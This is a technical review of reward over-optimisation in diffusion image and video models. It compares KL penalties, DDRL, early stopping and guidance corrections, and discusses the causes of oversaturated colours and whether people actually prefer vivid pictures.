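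Their method, DDRL, swaps the penalty for ordinary diffusion training. At each update the model earns reward for its own generated samples. It also has to predict the noise on images or videos from a fixed dataset, and pays for its errors. The dataset can be real, or it can be a batch of pictures that the base model generated beforehand. This prediction loss equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence taken in the other direction, from the dataset's distribution $q$ to the model $p$. Simply swapping the direction would change the optimum, so Ye and colleagues also transform the reward:

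$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\Big[-e^{-(r(x)-Z)/\beta}\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Raising $p(x)$ slightly changes this objective at the rate $-e^{-(r(x)-Z)/\beta} + q(x)/p(x)$. The rate is zero for every picture when

$$p(x) = q(x)\,e^{(r(x)-Z)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ is the constant that makes these probabilities add up to 1. The result has the same form as the optimum of the usual penalty, with the dataset in place of the base model. In practice Ye and colleagues left out the exponential and used scores normalised within each group, so the proof does not strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

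The reversed direction helps preserve variety, because the data loss grows whenever the model gets worse at reproducing something in the dataset, including pictures it has stopped making. A rising loss can also be a sign of reward hacking. Ye and colleagues found that once a checkpoint's diffusion loss had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly hacked.

In video tests against DDRL, DanceGRPO raised the reward by producing over-coloured, over-stylised clips. Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 blind comparisons, and on balance they preferred DDRL to the base model, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO in all eight settings. When the smaller Cosmos model generated video from text, the reward rose from 0.408 to 0.604 with DDRL and to 0.715 with DanceGRPO. It stayed at 0.408 with Flow-GRPO at a penalty weight of 0.01, so the penalty seems to have prevented any gain. The methods also differed in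 their use of guidance and number of denoising steps, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the training methods alone.

In the more relevant image test, Ye and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text correctly, using the base model's own pictures as the dataset. The last column shows the share of votes each method won against DDRL minus the share it lost.

| Method | Text accuracy | Match to prompt (CLIP) | ImageReward | Votes against DDRL |
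|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | 0.321 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.80 | −53.0 points |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.313 | 1.03 | −22.1 points |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL gave up about 0.02 in text accuracy but kept its other scores at the base model's level. The other two methods simplified the scenes and filled them with large central captions. Because the methods reached nearly equal reward, this is strong evidence for DDRL. The voters did not compare DDRL with the base model on this task, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed a loss of realism.

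### When the base model is itself oversaturated

All these methods rely on the reference model being worth staying near, which is doubtful for colour. Most of the generators that Fang and colleagues examined oversaturate, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 was far from the photographic average. GARDO and the text test of DDRL both used a model from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 family as the reference.

As in the earlier worked example, the proxy reward is saturation, people like a value of 0.45 best, and each distribution has a standard deviation of 0.05. This time the base model averages 0.50 and a set of real photographs averages 0.40. All of these numbers are made up for illustration.

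| Reference | Penalty weight | Mean saturation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base model | – | 0.50 | −2 |
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.525 | −3.25 |
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.55 | −5 |
| Real photographs | 0.10 | 0.425 | −1.25 |
| Real photographs | 0.05 | 0.45 | −1 |

When the oversaturated base model is the reference, any amount of tuning makes the pictures worse, and the heaviest penalty only brings back the base model's colours. DDRL would give the same result if its dataset came from that base model. AIG would give a value between the base model's 0.50 and the tuned model's higher value, and scaling down the LoRA weights should have much the same effect. When real photographs are the reference, the same penalty weights improve the pictures.

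The penalty also limits improvement when the reward is sound. Suppose the reward equals the true value, the penalty weight is 2, and the base model is again the reference. The average then moves from 0.50 to 0.475, only halfway to what people like. Jena and colleagues call this general problem reference mismatch, and give it as one reason to leave the tuned model unconstrained in the late steps.

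Classifier-free guidance complicates the choice of reference. Ye and colleagues note that Flow-GRPO trains with guidance on, so its starting point probably includes the extra saturation from guidance. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that, besides limiting drift, tuning should preserve the part of each update that agrees with the pretrained model's guidance. That part is valuable because guidance improves results. Turning it on at a scale of 5 raised the untuned Z-Image model's score from 0.258 to 0.667 on GenEval and from 0.35 to 0.53 on MANIQA, an image-quality metric. But guidance also saturates colours at high scales, so a method that preserves its effect could preserve some of the saturation too.

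Using real data avoids inheriting the base model's colours, and some methods now use it as the target. Passaro and colleagues cite DistWise, which uses the FID between a large set of generated pictures and real data as the reward. The developer has to choose the real pictures. A dataset of ordinary photographs would correct an oversaturated street scene, but would also pull a neon sign or an anime poster towards photographic colours.

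## Early stopping, and whether a penalty does more than stop early

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to tune the model without a penalty and stop while the pictures are still good. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and keeps the best one. Early stopping needs no reference model or penalty weight, but someone has to judge when to stop.

### Why the training reward cannot pick the moment

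The proxy reward keeps rising after picture quality has peaked, so a developer who watches only the reward will think the run is going well throughout. Over-optimisation may not show up in the metrics, unlike a breakdown of training such as the one that cut short Hong and colleagues' HPS run.

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) gives an example of over-optimisation with a reward unrelated to colour or taste. The team trained a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make in 5 denoising steps what the original makes in 50. The reward was the similarity between the two models' finished pictures from the same noise and prompt, as measured by pretrained image networks such as CLIP. Most of the improvement came in the first ten of 20 planned epochs. After that the reward stayed high or kept rising, but the pictures stopped improving. The team continued one run to epoch 50, and its pictures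 held steady for a few epochs past epoch 20 and then degraded. By epoch 35 they had structured artefacts, which the reward did not penalise.

Their explanation starts from what such a reward can detect. A network $f$ turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, and for a small change $\delta$ to the picture

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the network's derivatives. Any change with $J\delta = 0$ leaves the reward where it was, to a first approximation. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. A network that outputs 1,000 numbers can respond to at most 1,000 independent directions of change, so more than 785,000 directions have no first-order effect on the score. Once the copy matches the original in the directions that count, it can drift in the others. Adding more networks narrows the gap, because a change then has to escape all of them.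 A reward that combined four networks gave the lowest FID on both of the image models that the team tested, although some smaller combinations did worse than CLIP alone.

Stopping this run when the reward levelled off would have worked well, since the reward peaked between epochs 12 and 17 for every reward of this type. But a colour score, unlike similarity, does not level off near the best pictures. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues also added a reward for small JPEG files, the pictures lost fine detail and moved towards large, dark, nearly uniform areas. They point out that going too far in the intended direction ends in a useless flat field of colour. The same is true of a colour score, so whether a faded picture ends up vivid or garish depends only on when training stops.

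### Signals for stopping

#### FID on held-out pictures

Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose the length of training by tracking FID on a small set of pictures, generated from prompts that they used neither for training nor for the final tests. They did this once for each image model and settled on 20 epochs for Stable Diffusion and 100 for a model that makes 64-pixel pictures. Every result they report, including those for rival methods, comes from the checkpoint at the end of that fixed training length, which guards against picking a lucky checkpoint separately for each method.

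FID can work as a stopping signal only with a suitable reference. Measured against real photographs, it can fall at first and then rise, and the turning point is a reasonable place to stop. Measured against the base model's own pictures, it starts near zero and can only grow, so it shows how far the model has moved but has no turning point. FID responds to colour, since Li and colleagues cut one method's FID by nearly a third just by rescaling saturation. But it also responds to subject matter, so a change in the subjects the model draws can hide a change in its colours.

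#### Scores that took no part in training

Developers can also track scores from reward models they did not train on. *Explore or Converge?* gives an unusually full set of such scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It trained seven methods on the LAION aesthetic score until each came close to 6.0, then measured the other scores. Its own method, SGPO, splits denoising into three stages, rewarding the early steps for moving away from pure noise, the middle steps for the aesthetic score, and the late steps for staying close to the base model's picture. The table shows four of the methods.

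| Method | Aesthetic (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | – |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 95.2 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 63.3 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 101.4 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 49.4 |

When DDPO had gained only half a point on the aesthetic score, all three unseen preference scores had already fallen below the base model's. A developer who used those three scores to decide when to stop would have stopped DDPO sooner. At the same aesthetic score, SGPO had improved on two of the three, so its training could continue. In the study, SGPO was largely robust until the aesthetic score reached about 7, with a minor decline late in training. That threshold is specific to this method and model, so other developers cannot use it as a general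 limit.

TDPO had the worst FID here, although in its developers' tests it preserved variety better than DDPO at an aesthetic score of 7. The two studies used different prompts and settings, and each study's results favoured its own method, so the rankings at equal reward are less certain than either table suggests.

When judging colour, unseen scores have the weakness that Fang and colleagues exposed with recoloured photographs. If the training reward and the monitoring score both favour vivid pictures, the monitoring score keeps rising after the colours have become unnatural, and the developer stops too late. A developer can also easily compute average saturation for every checkpoint and compare it with that of photographs of similar subjects. The rise in diffusion loss that Ye and colleagues linked to hacking is another signal, and it does not depend on a reward model.

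#### People

Human judgement comes closest to the true objective, but it is too slow to use on every checkpoint. Automatic signals can narrow the choice to a few checkpoints, which people then compare on prompts that were not used to select them. The wording of the question also matters, because raters tend to prefer vivid pictures.

### The case that a penalty only slows training

If a well-timed stop works, a KL penalty may be no more than an expensive way of stopping early. The idea comes from work on language models. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the human judge. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and the team tuned a language model on the proxies. They could then look up the true score at every stage. Writing $d$ for the square root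 of the KL divergence from the base model, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

with fitted constants $a$ and $b$ that changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. The curve climbs, peaks where $\ln d = a/b - 1$, and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing.

Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty. At a given distance from the base model, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score but no better gold score. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, so they compared its effect to early stopping. They cautioned that the result could depend heavily on training settings.

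*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a similar claim for images. A penalty slowed reward growth, but hacking looked much the same in runs with and without it that reached comparable rewards. The study concludes that a penalty mainly changes how long optimisation takes and cannot repair a faulty reward. It gives no measurements for the similarity in hacking, so the size of any remaining difference is unknown.

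In the study, adding HPS as a second reward to training on GenEval made the simplified scenes richer and delayed the hacking. The shortcuts could still take over with long enough training, so the study keeps early stopping as a safeguard.

Part of that delay may again come from slower optimisation. In the study's runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the GenEval score after 300 iterations was 0.976 when training on GenEval alone and 0.924 when training on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together. The gap was wider on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 0.639 against 0.499. A fair test of the second reward would compare pictures at the same GenEval score, as the study did for the penalty.

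### Evidence that a penalty does more

In the aesthetic-score comparison, DPOK uses a KL penalty and DDPO does not. At nearly the same training reward, DPOK's FID was a third lower. Its score on NIQE, an automatic measure of how unnatural a picture looks, was 4.8, against 7.0 for DDPO and 4.1 for the base model. These results are evidence against the claim that equal reward means equal damage. But DPOK gained about a tenth less reward than DDPO and had a worse ImageReward score, and the algorithms differ in other ways. The table gives no FID for the base model, which suggests that its pictures were the reference. If so, a penalty for moving away from the base model would improve FID almost by definition.

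The late stage of SGPO supports the same conclusion. It replaces the preference reward with a pull towards the base model's picture. Adding it to the other two stages shortened the time to reach a PickScore of 22.2 from 6.8 hours to 6.6, and raised CLIP, which measures the match to the prompt, from 0.241 to 0.244. The differences are small, but the restraint did not slow training here.

In He and colleagues' runs with DiffusionNFT, the penalised model took three times as many steps as the unpenalised one to reach a similar GenEval score. Its HPSv3 score was then far higher, but its PickScore was almost the same. Judged by PickScore, the penalty appears only to slow over-optimisation, whereas judged by HPSv3 it appears to reduce it.

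The clearest evidence for a penalty is still Uehara and colleagues' DNA experiment, but it compared models only at the end of training. The unpenalised model must have had lower learned rewards before it reached a perfect score, and one of those earlier checkpoints might have had a better true reward than the final one.

*ReDiF* did not test its KL penalty separately, so its results don't show whether the penalty delayed over-optimisation. The 64-pixel model had the penalty, and its FID stayed nearly flat from epoch 100 to epoch 200. Stable Diffusion had no penalty and showed artefacts by epoch 35. Tighkhorshid and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to image size, since a smaller image offers fewer directions to exploit.

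Another difference is that Gao and colleagues compared models at equal distance from the base, whereas the image studies compared them at equal reward. In Gao and colleagues' setting, a penalised model reaches a given proxy score at a smaller distance. Past the peak in gold score, a smaller distance means a better one, so the penalised model would look better at equal proxy reward even though its best gold score was no higher. That best score matters most to a developer who can stop training at any point.

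### When the two coincide

A case with an exact solution shows what the answer depends on. Describe each picture by a few numbers $x$, such as measures of colour and texture. Let the base model's pictures follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let the reward be linear, $r(x) = g^\top x$. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the base distribution by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

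$$-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + \tfrac1\beta g^\top x = -\tfrac12 (x-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-m) + \text{const}, \qquad m = \mu + \tfrac1\beta\Sigma g$$

The best penalised model therefore has the same spread as the base model, but its mean is shifted in the direction $\Sigma g$. Weakening the penalty shifts the mean further in the same direction.

Now remove the penalty and train the mean directly. The average reward is $g^\top m$, whose gradient is $g$, so plain gradient training moves the mean along $g$. Natural-gradient training instead takes the direction that gains the most reward for a given KL divergence. Moving the mean by $v$ costs $\tfrac12 v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$, so that direction is $\Sigma g$. After training for a time $t$, the two methods have reached

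$$m_{\text{plain}} = \mu + t\,g, \qquad m_{\text{natural}} = \mu + t\,\Sigma g$$

Stopping the natural-gradient run at $t = 1/\beta$ gives exactly the penalised optimum, so the two models are identical whatever the true objective. Plain gradient training follows the same line only if $\Sigma g$ points the same way as $g$, for example when every direction has the same variance.

Suppose there are two directions, with variances 1 and 0.01, and $g = (1,1)$. The base model varies freely in the first, which might be overall colour. It hardly varies in the second, which might be fine coloured noise on smooth surfaces. Move each mean by one unit in the first direction:

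| Path | Move | Reward gained | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised optimum or natural gradient | (1, 0.01) | 1.01 | 0.505 |
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | 2 | 50.5 |

The plain path has gone ten standard deviations in the second direction. It has also gained more reward than the other path, so it is fairer to compare them with the plain path stopped at a reward of 1.01. Its KL divergence is then 12.9, still about 25 times that of the other path.

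Whether the shorter route makes better pictures depends on what people want. Let the true value be minus the squared distance between the mean and people's favourite point, with distance measured in the base model's standard deviations. The table shows the best true value each path can reach with perfect stopping.

| Favourite point | Base model | Best on the penalised path | Best on the plain path |
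|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): more colour, no added noise | −1 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| (1, 1): the rare feature is wanted too | −101 | −97.0 | 0 |

In the upper row, stopping plain training early gains almost nothing, because the noise does harm long before the colour is right. In the lower row, the base model lacks something that people want, and the penalty keeps the model from learning it.

#### Beyond the Gaussian case

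The match between natural gradients and penalties does not need a normal distribution or a linear reward. If training could adjust the probability of every picture freely, the natural gradient would change each one at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_t(x) = r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[r]$$

Probability shifts towards pictures with above-average reward. The average reward does not depend on $x$, so integrating from the base model $q$ gives $p_t(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, which is again the penalised optimum with $\beta = 1/t$. Fan and colleagues' repeated reweighting follows the same path in discrete steps.

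Real training changes millions of network weights, so it follows neither path exactly. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many tuning methods share one form of update. It pushes the model towards higher reward and, when there is a KL penalty, pulls it towards the base model in proportion to the difference between the two. Clipped methods also pull the model towards its previous version. At the start of training the model is the base model, so the KL pull is zero and the first update is the same with or without the penalty.

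After that the penalty can turn the path as well as slow it. In the two-direction example, plain gradient training with a penalty moves the mean in direction $i$, with variance $\Sigma_{ii}$, by

$$\frac{\Sigma_{ii}\,g_i}{\beta}\Big(1 - e^{-\beta t/\Sigma_{ii}}\Big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, movement in the low-variance direction has nearly reached its limit of 0.01 by $t = 0.05$. At $t = 1$ the run has moved by (0.63, 0.01), with a reward gain of 0.64 and a KL divergence of 0.2. An unpenalised run with the same reward gain has moved by (0.32, 0.32), at a KL divergence of 5.2, and its model would look more hacked.

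The example suggests that each side of the dispute could be right about different kinds of fault. A general shift towards stronger colour at first stays within the range of pictures that the base model already makes. The earlier saturation example had only one direction of change, so every penalty weight in that table matches a stopping time. The collapse into favoured colours, styles and plain backgrounds described in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* may be similar, which would explain why the penalty made so little difference there. A penalty should be best at suppressing stripes, grain and other patterns that the base model almost never produces. DPOK's better NIQE score fits this account, but nobody appears to have tested it by type of fault.

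### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would use the same base model, reward and optimiser in two arms. One arm would train without a penalty, and the other would train with several penalty weights until each run settled. Both would save frequent checkpoints to score on the true objective. The scores could come from a large gold reward model trained on human choices, with smaller proxies learning from its labels, as in Gao and colleagues' design. The gold model would first have to pass the recoloured-photograph test, or the experiment could not detect oversaturation.

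Two plots would show the result. The first would plot the true objective against the proxy reward. If a penalty only changes the pace of optimisation, the penalised checkpoints will fall on the unpenalised curve. If it does more, their curve will peak higher. The second would plot the proxy reward against the KL divergence, to show whether the two arms reach the same reward at different divergences. Lee and colleagues already draw plots like these for several tuning methods. Their redesign of one flow-matching method raised the reward faster at a similar trade-off with KL divergence, while a redesign for a diffusion model improved the trade-off. They do not measure the true objective, and they state that their redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking.

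Human raters should then compare the best checkpoint from each arm on prompts that weren't used to choose it. If 55% of people preferred one arm, detecting that reliably would take roughly 800 independent votes, many more than the 100 pairs some of the studies above used. The raters should judge colour separately from artefacts, because the Gaussian example predicts a larger benefit for artefacts. Running the test with both reward backpropagation and a policy gradient would show whether the result depends on the optimiser.

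If the two arms perform equally well, the compute they require also matters. A single unpenalised run contains every possible stopping point, whereas each penalty weight requires a separate run. However, a penalised run that has settled at a suitable weight can continue for another thousand steps without harm, unlike an unpenalised run.

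## Other causes of oversaturation, and whether vivid images are a fault

Diffusion models without reward tuning can also produce oversaturated colours, because of how they generate images, how they were distilled to run in fewer steps, or which pictures they were trained on. Garish images from a reward-tuned model may therefore have a cause other than the reward. Strong colour may not be a fault either, since many people like it.

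### Why a high guidance scale saturates colours

Of these other causes, researchers understand classifier-free guidance best. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, trace the effect to one part of the guidance update. They work with the network's estimate of the finished picture instead of its noise prediction. Write $\hat{x}_c$ for the estimate with the prompt and $\hat{x}_\varnothing$ for the estimate without it. At guidance scale $s$, the sampler uses

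$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}_c + (s-1)\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \hat{x}_c - \hat{x}_\varnothing$$

The update $\Delta$ has a part that points the same way as $\hat{x}_c$ and a part $\Delta_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$\Delta = \rho\,\hat{x}_c + \Delta_\perp, \qquad \rho = \frac{\langle \Delta, \hat{x}_c\rangle}{\langle \hat{x}_c, \hat{x}_c\rangle}$$

Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$\hat{x} = \big[1 + (s-1)\rho\big]\,\hat{x}_c + (s-1)\,\Delta_\perp$$

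When $\rho$ is positive, the bracket exceeds 1 and multiplies the whole estimate. If $\rho$ were 0.02, for example, a scale of 7.5 would multiply it by 1.13 and a scale of 15 by 1.28, at every step where $\rho$ had that value. Diffusion models usually store pixel values between −1 and 1, with mid-grey at zero, so the multiplication pushes each channel away from mid-grey, which is nearly what a saturation slider does. It multiplies the colourfulness score by the same factor until channels clip, and also raises contrast.

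A likely reason for a positive $\rho$ is that the estimate at a noisy step is roughly an average of all the pictures that could still emerge, and averages look dull. Without the prompt, more pictures remain possible, so the average is duller. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) illustrates this by extrapolating from the average of all training pictures through the average goldfinch picture. Larger scales amplified the goldfinch features, and very large ones oversaturated the results.

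Most text-to-image models work on compressed pictures, whose numbers are not pixel values. Sadat and colleagues expect the same intuition to hold there, and Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some support for it in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*. They added a constant to one channel of the compressed picture and decoded the result. In the image compressors of several Stable Diffusion models, FLUX and FLUX.2, a small constant changed the colour but not the content, while a larger one also changed edges and textures. This evidence is indirect, because guidance multiplies the numbers instead of adding a constant, but it fits the pattern in which colours become strong before detail is damaged.

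#### Corrections

Sadat and colleagues' method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), makes the correction that follows from the formula. It keeps $\Delta_\perp$ and shrinks the parallel part, often to zero. It also caps the length of each update and subtracts some of the previous steps' updates so that guidance doesn't keep pushing in the same direction. On Stable Diffusion XL, these calculations take 0.45 milliseconds per step, compared with about 130 for one pass through the network.

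They measured saturation in the HSV colour system, where a pixel's saturation is the difference between its largest and smallest channel values, divided by the largest. EDM2 and DiT, in the first three rows of the table, generate images of ImageNet classes, and the other models generate images from text.

| Model | Guidance scale | Saturation: ordinary guidance | Saturation: APG | FID: ordinary guidance | FID: APG |
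|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 10.42 | 6.49 |
| EDM2-XXL | 2 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 8.65 | 4.94 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 19.14 | 9.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 27.53 | 22.21 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 26.29 | 25.35 |

Sadat and colleagues count lower saturation as better, although a picture can also be too grey. They also compared pixel values with those of 100 real ImageNet pictures and found that APG's were closer than those from ordinary guidance. For Stable Diffusion XL, saturation fell by more than a third while FID barely changed, so it is unclear whether APG reduced saturation too much there.

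The removal tests on EDM2-S also complicate the explanation. Without the projection, the method gave a saturation of 0.37, far below the 0.46 of ordinary guidance, so the cap and the subtraction must reduce saturation as well. Sample pictures better support the parallel part's role. Guidance with only the parallel part made pictures more saturated than unguided ones and hardly better, while the part at right angles improved quality without the strong colour.

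Later work has extended the projection to other kinds of guidance. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) applies it to autoguidance, which steers a model away from a weaker version of itself. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the update's length. Pictures became oversaturated above a scale of about 2 without projection, and above 2.5 to 3 with it. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) combines APG's projection with a split of the update by frequency, and reports more realistic colours. For flow-matching models, *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) instead reduces the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions, which makes the result less sensitive to the scale.

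A sampler can also stop applying guidance early. In *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance*, dropping guidance after step 12 or 16 of 20 gave nearly the same FID as keeping it throughout, but the guidance scale was only 2. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) does not use classifier-free guidance. It plots the saturation of its images beside that of real images, which is a better test than assuming that lower saturation is better.

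### Colour after distillation

Video generators are often distilled, meaning that a student model learns to do in a few steps what its teacher does in dozens. *PDMD* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a common form called Distribution Matching Distillation (DMD). DMD needs no reward model, but its videos can still grow steadily more saturated during training.

DMD adds noise to a video that the student has made, and two networks then estimate how to remove it. One is the frozen teacher. The other, called the critic, keeps learning what the student currently produces. The student's update runs against the difference

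$$d = s_{\text{critic}} - s_{\text{teacher}}$$

With a perfect critic, this moves the student towards the teacher's distribution. A real critic makes errors and can lag behind the changing student, and its errors affect successive updates. On the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, the DMD student's score on VBench, an automatic video benchmark, peaked after 1,500 iterations and had fallen to 56.1 by 7,500. On a larger model, MiniMax-H3, a tenfold lower learning rate postponed the peak but did not prevent the oversaturation. This rise and fall looks much like reward over-optimisation, although the training involved no reward.

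The repair in PDMD takes the critic's estimate of the clean video, subtracts the student's video to get $r$, and removes the part of the update that lies along $r$:

$$d_\perp = d - \frac{\langle d, r\rangle}{\langle r, r\rangle}\,r$$

For a given noisy input, $r$ equals the critic's error on average, so the projection removes some of that error. On MiniMax-H3, the projection typically removed 12% of the update's length, and training stayed stable. Removing a random direction did not help.

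Wang, Yuan and colleagues report two colour statistics. Chroma is the distance from grey in the Lab colour space, $C^* = \sqrt{a^{*2}+b^{*2}}$, averaged over pixels. Saturation is mean chroma divided by mean lightness $L^*$. The last column below is chroma divided by saturation, which approximates mean lightness on a scale where white is 100.

| Wan2.1 version | Saturation | Chroma | Approximate lightness |
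|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 50 steps | 0.587 | 21.5 | 37 |
| Undistilled, 4 steps | 1.233 | 27.6 | 22 |
| rCM, 4 steps | 0.633 | 23.6 | 37 |
| AnyFlow, 4 steps | 0.607 | 25.9 | 43 |
| DMD, 4 steps | 0.709 | 23.5 | 33 |
| DMD2, 4 steps | 0.437 | 17.9 | 41 |
| PDMD, 4 steps | 0.476 | 17.9 | 38 |

DMD's saturation is 21% above the teacher's and PDMD's is 19% below it. Part of DMD's increase comes from its videos being darker, since its chroma is only 9% higher. AnyFlow's chroma is 20% higher, but its saturation is only 3% higher, so DMD has the stronger colour if measured by saturation and AnyFlow if measured by chroma. The undistilled model's saturation more than doubles at 4 steps, again largely because the videos are darker, so the effect of changing the number of steps can be mistaken for a change in colour.

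The teacher runs its network twice per step, as classifier-free guidance requires, so its saturation of 0.587 may be partly due to guidance. The table has no row for real videos to compare it with. Wang, Yuan and colleagues warn that lower saturation alone does not show better quality.

### Training pictures chosen by an aesthetic score

Colour bias can also enter before any tuning, through the choice of training pictures. Developers often filter them with the LAION aesthetic predictor. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes a write-up by Krea, a company that builds image generators, which found this predictor highly biased towards bright images, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and pictures of women. Krea argues that the filter passes those biases on to the base model. Brightness is different from saturation, so this explains only part of the look.

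A developer who filters training data with this predictor and then fine-tunes the model on its scores pushes the model in the same direction twice. A penalty for moving away from the base model can undo only the second push, because the base model was already trained on the filtered data.

### Tracing saturation to the reward

The simplest way to test whether guidance is responsible is to switch it off. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* did so in all its experiments, partly to avoid the colour artefacts that guidance often adds. Tuning on human-preference rewards still made the images collapse into recurring styles and colours, so this collapse can happen without guidance during tuning or sampling. However, the study gives no saturation figures, and recurring colours aren't necessarily strong ones.

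The drawback of this control is that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts from a lower GenEval score without guidance, 0.20 compared with 0.63 in the Flow-GRPO experiments. Tuning then has to teach the model some of what guidance would have supplied, and the model may learn the strong colours too.

Some models do not allow the control. FLUX.1-dev learned to imitate guided output in a single pass, so guidance is part of its weights. FLUX.1 Krea, which Black Forest Labs built with Krea, has a similar history. A commenter on Hacker News quotes Krea as saying it fine-tuned a guidance-distilled model "directly on a classifier-free guided distribution". The sample code on the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea dev*, sets a guidance scale of 4.5. Nobody can tell from such a model's pictures alone how much of their colour comes from preference data and how much from guidance.

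A fuller design would generate pictures from the base model and the tuned model at several guidance scales, with the same prompts, random seeds and number of steps. Writing $S(m,s)$ for the average saturation of model $m$ at scale $s$, the quantity of interest is

$$S(\text{tuned}, s) - S(\text{base}, s)$$

If the tuned model's colours are already stronger than the base model's at guidance scale $s=1$, tuning strengthened them without help from guidance at sampling time. If the gap appears only at high scales, tuning has made the model more sensitive to guidance.

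Even then the cause could be the tuning procedure, as the DMD students show. A third model, tuned for as long on random scores, would show how far the procedure alone makes a model drift. Swapping one real reward for another tests the reward more directly. Wang, Li and colleagues' FLUX.1-dev runs, whose images became oversaturated under HPSv2 and dark under UnifiedReward, come closest to this design. Fang and colleagues' test with recoloured photographs involves no generator, but it shows only the direction of a reward model's colour preference, not how strongly tuning would push a generator that way.

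### Whether people want vivid pictures

Vivid images may reflect what people prefer, since reward models are trained on the choices of raters, who often pick the more colourful image. Someone who asks for a beach at sunset may prefer a redder sky than any camera would record, and many photographers also make the colours in their own pictures stronger. The average saturation of photographs is also a poor standard for judging a poster or a cartoon.

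Vivid colours are harder to defend when the prompt asks for a photograph, because they can make the picture more attractive but less like what the user requested.

Raters do not always prefer the more vivid option either. In the PDMD study, 20 people compared pairs of clips. On Wan2.1, they preferred PDMD to its more saturated teacher on visual quality by 17.6 percentage points, and to DMD by 53.6. They also preferred PDMD to DMD2 by 39.5 points, although the two have the same chroma. On MiniMax-H3, they preferred the teacher by 35.4 points, and the teacher was again more saturated (0.405 against 0.357). These votes are evidence against a simple rule that people prefer more vivid clips, but they do not show how much colour people like, because the clips also differed in texture and sharpness.

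*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, a Tencent paper, reports human ratings of realism, aesthetics and overall preference. Methods that directly maximised the reward, including the paper's own Direct-Align, scored below untuned FLUX on realism, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. The full method, SRPO, beat FLUX on all three and raised the share of pictures rated excellent from 8.2% to 38.9%, with no extra training data. On photographic prompts, SRPO still did better when FLUX was given extra words asking for realism.

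These results suggest that a model can become more realistic without becoming less popular. The team evaluated its own method, but SRPO's high score on Fang and colleagues' colour fidelity metric offers some outside support. Its gains also went beyond colour, since realism depends on lighting and texture too.

Quick comparisons between images might favour a look that people tire of. To test this, researchers could show people one picture at several saturation levels and ask separately which they prefer and which looks most like a photograph. They could then give the same people a generator with a saturation slider and record the setting they use after a few weeks. If people settled on less saturation than they first preferred, that would show that quick comparisons exaggerate their taste for colour.

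### Developers on the "AI look"

Some companies now treat strong colour as a defect. When Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025, it promised no "AI look" and no blown-out highlights, in an announcement reproduced in The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. In its own post, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company calls oversaturated textures a known issue in text-to-image generation and claims that the model matches its closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests.

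If that claim is right, a model trained to avoid oversaturation can be as popular as one that was not. But the post gives no vote counts, and the company had a product to promote. The two models also differ in more than saturation, so the result could not isolate the effect of colour.

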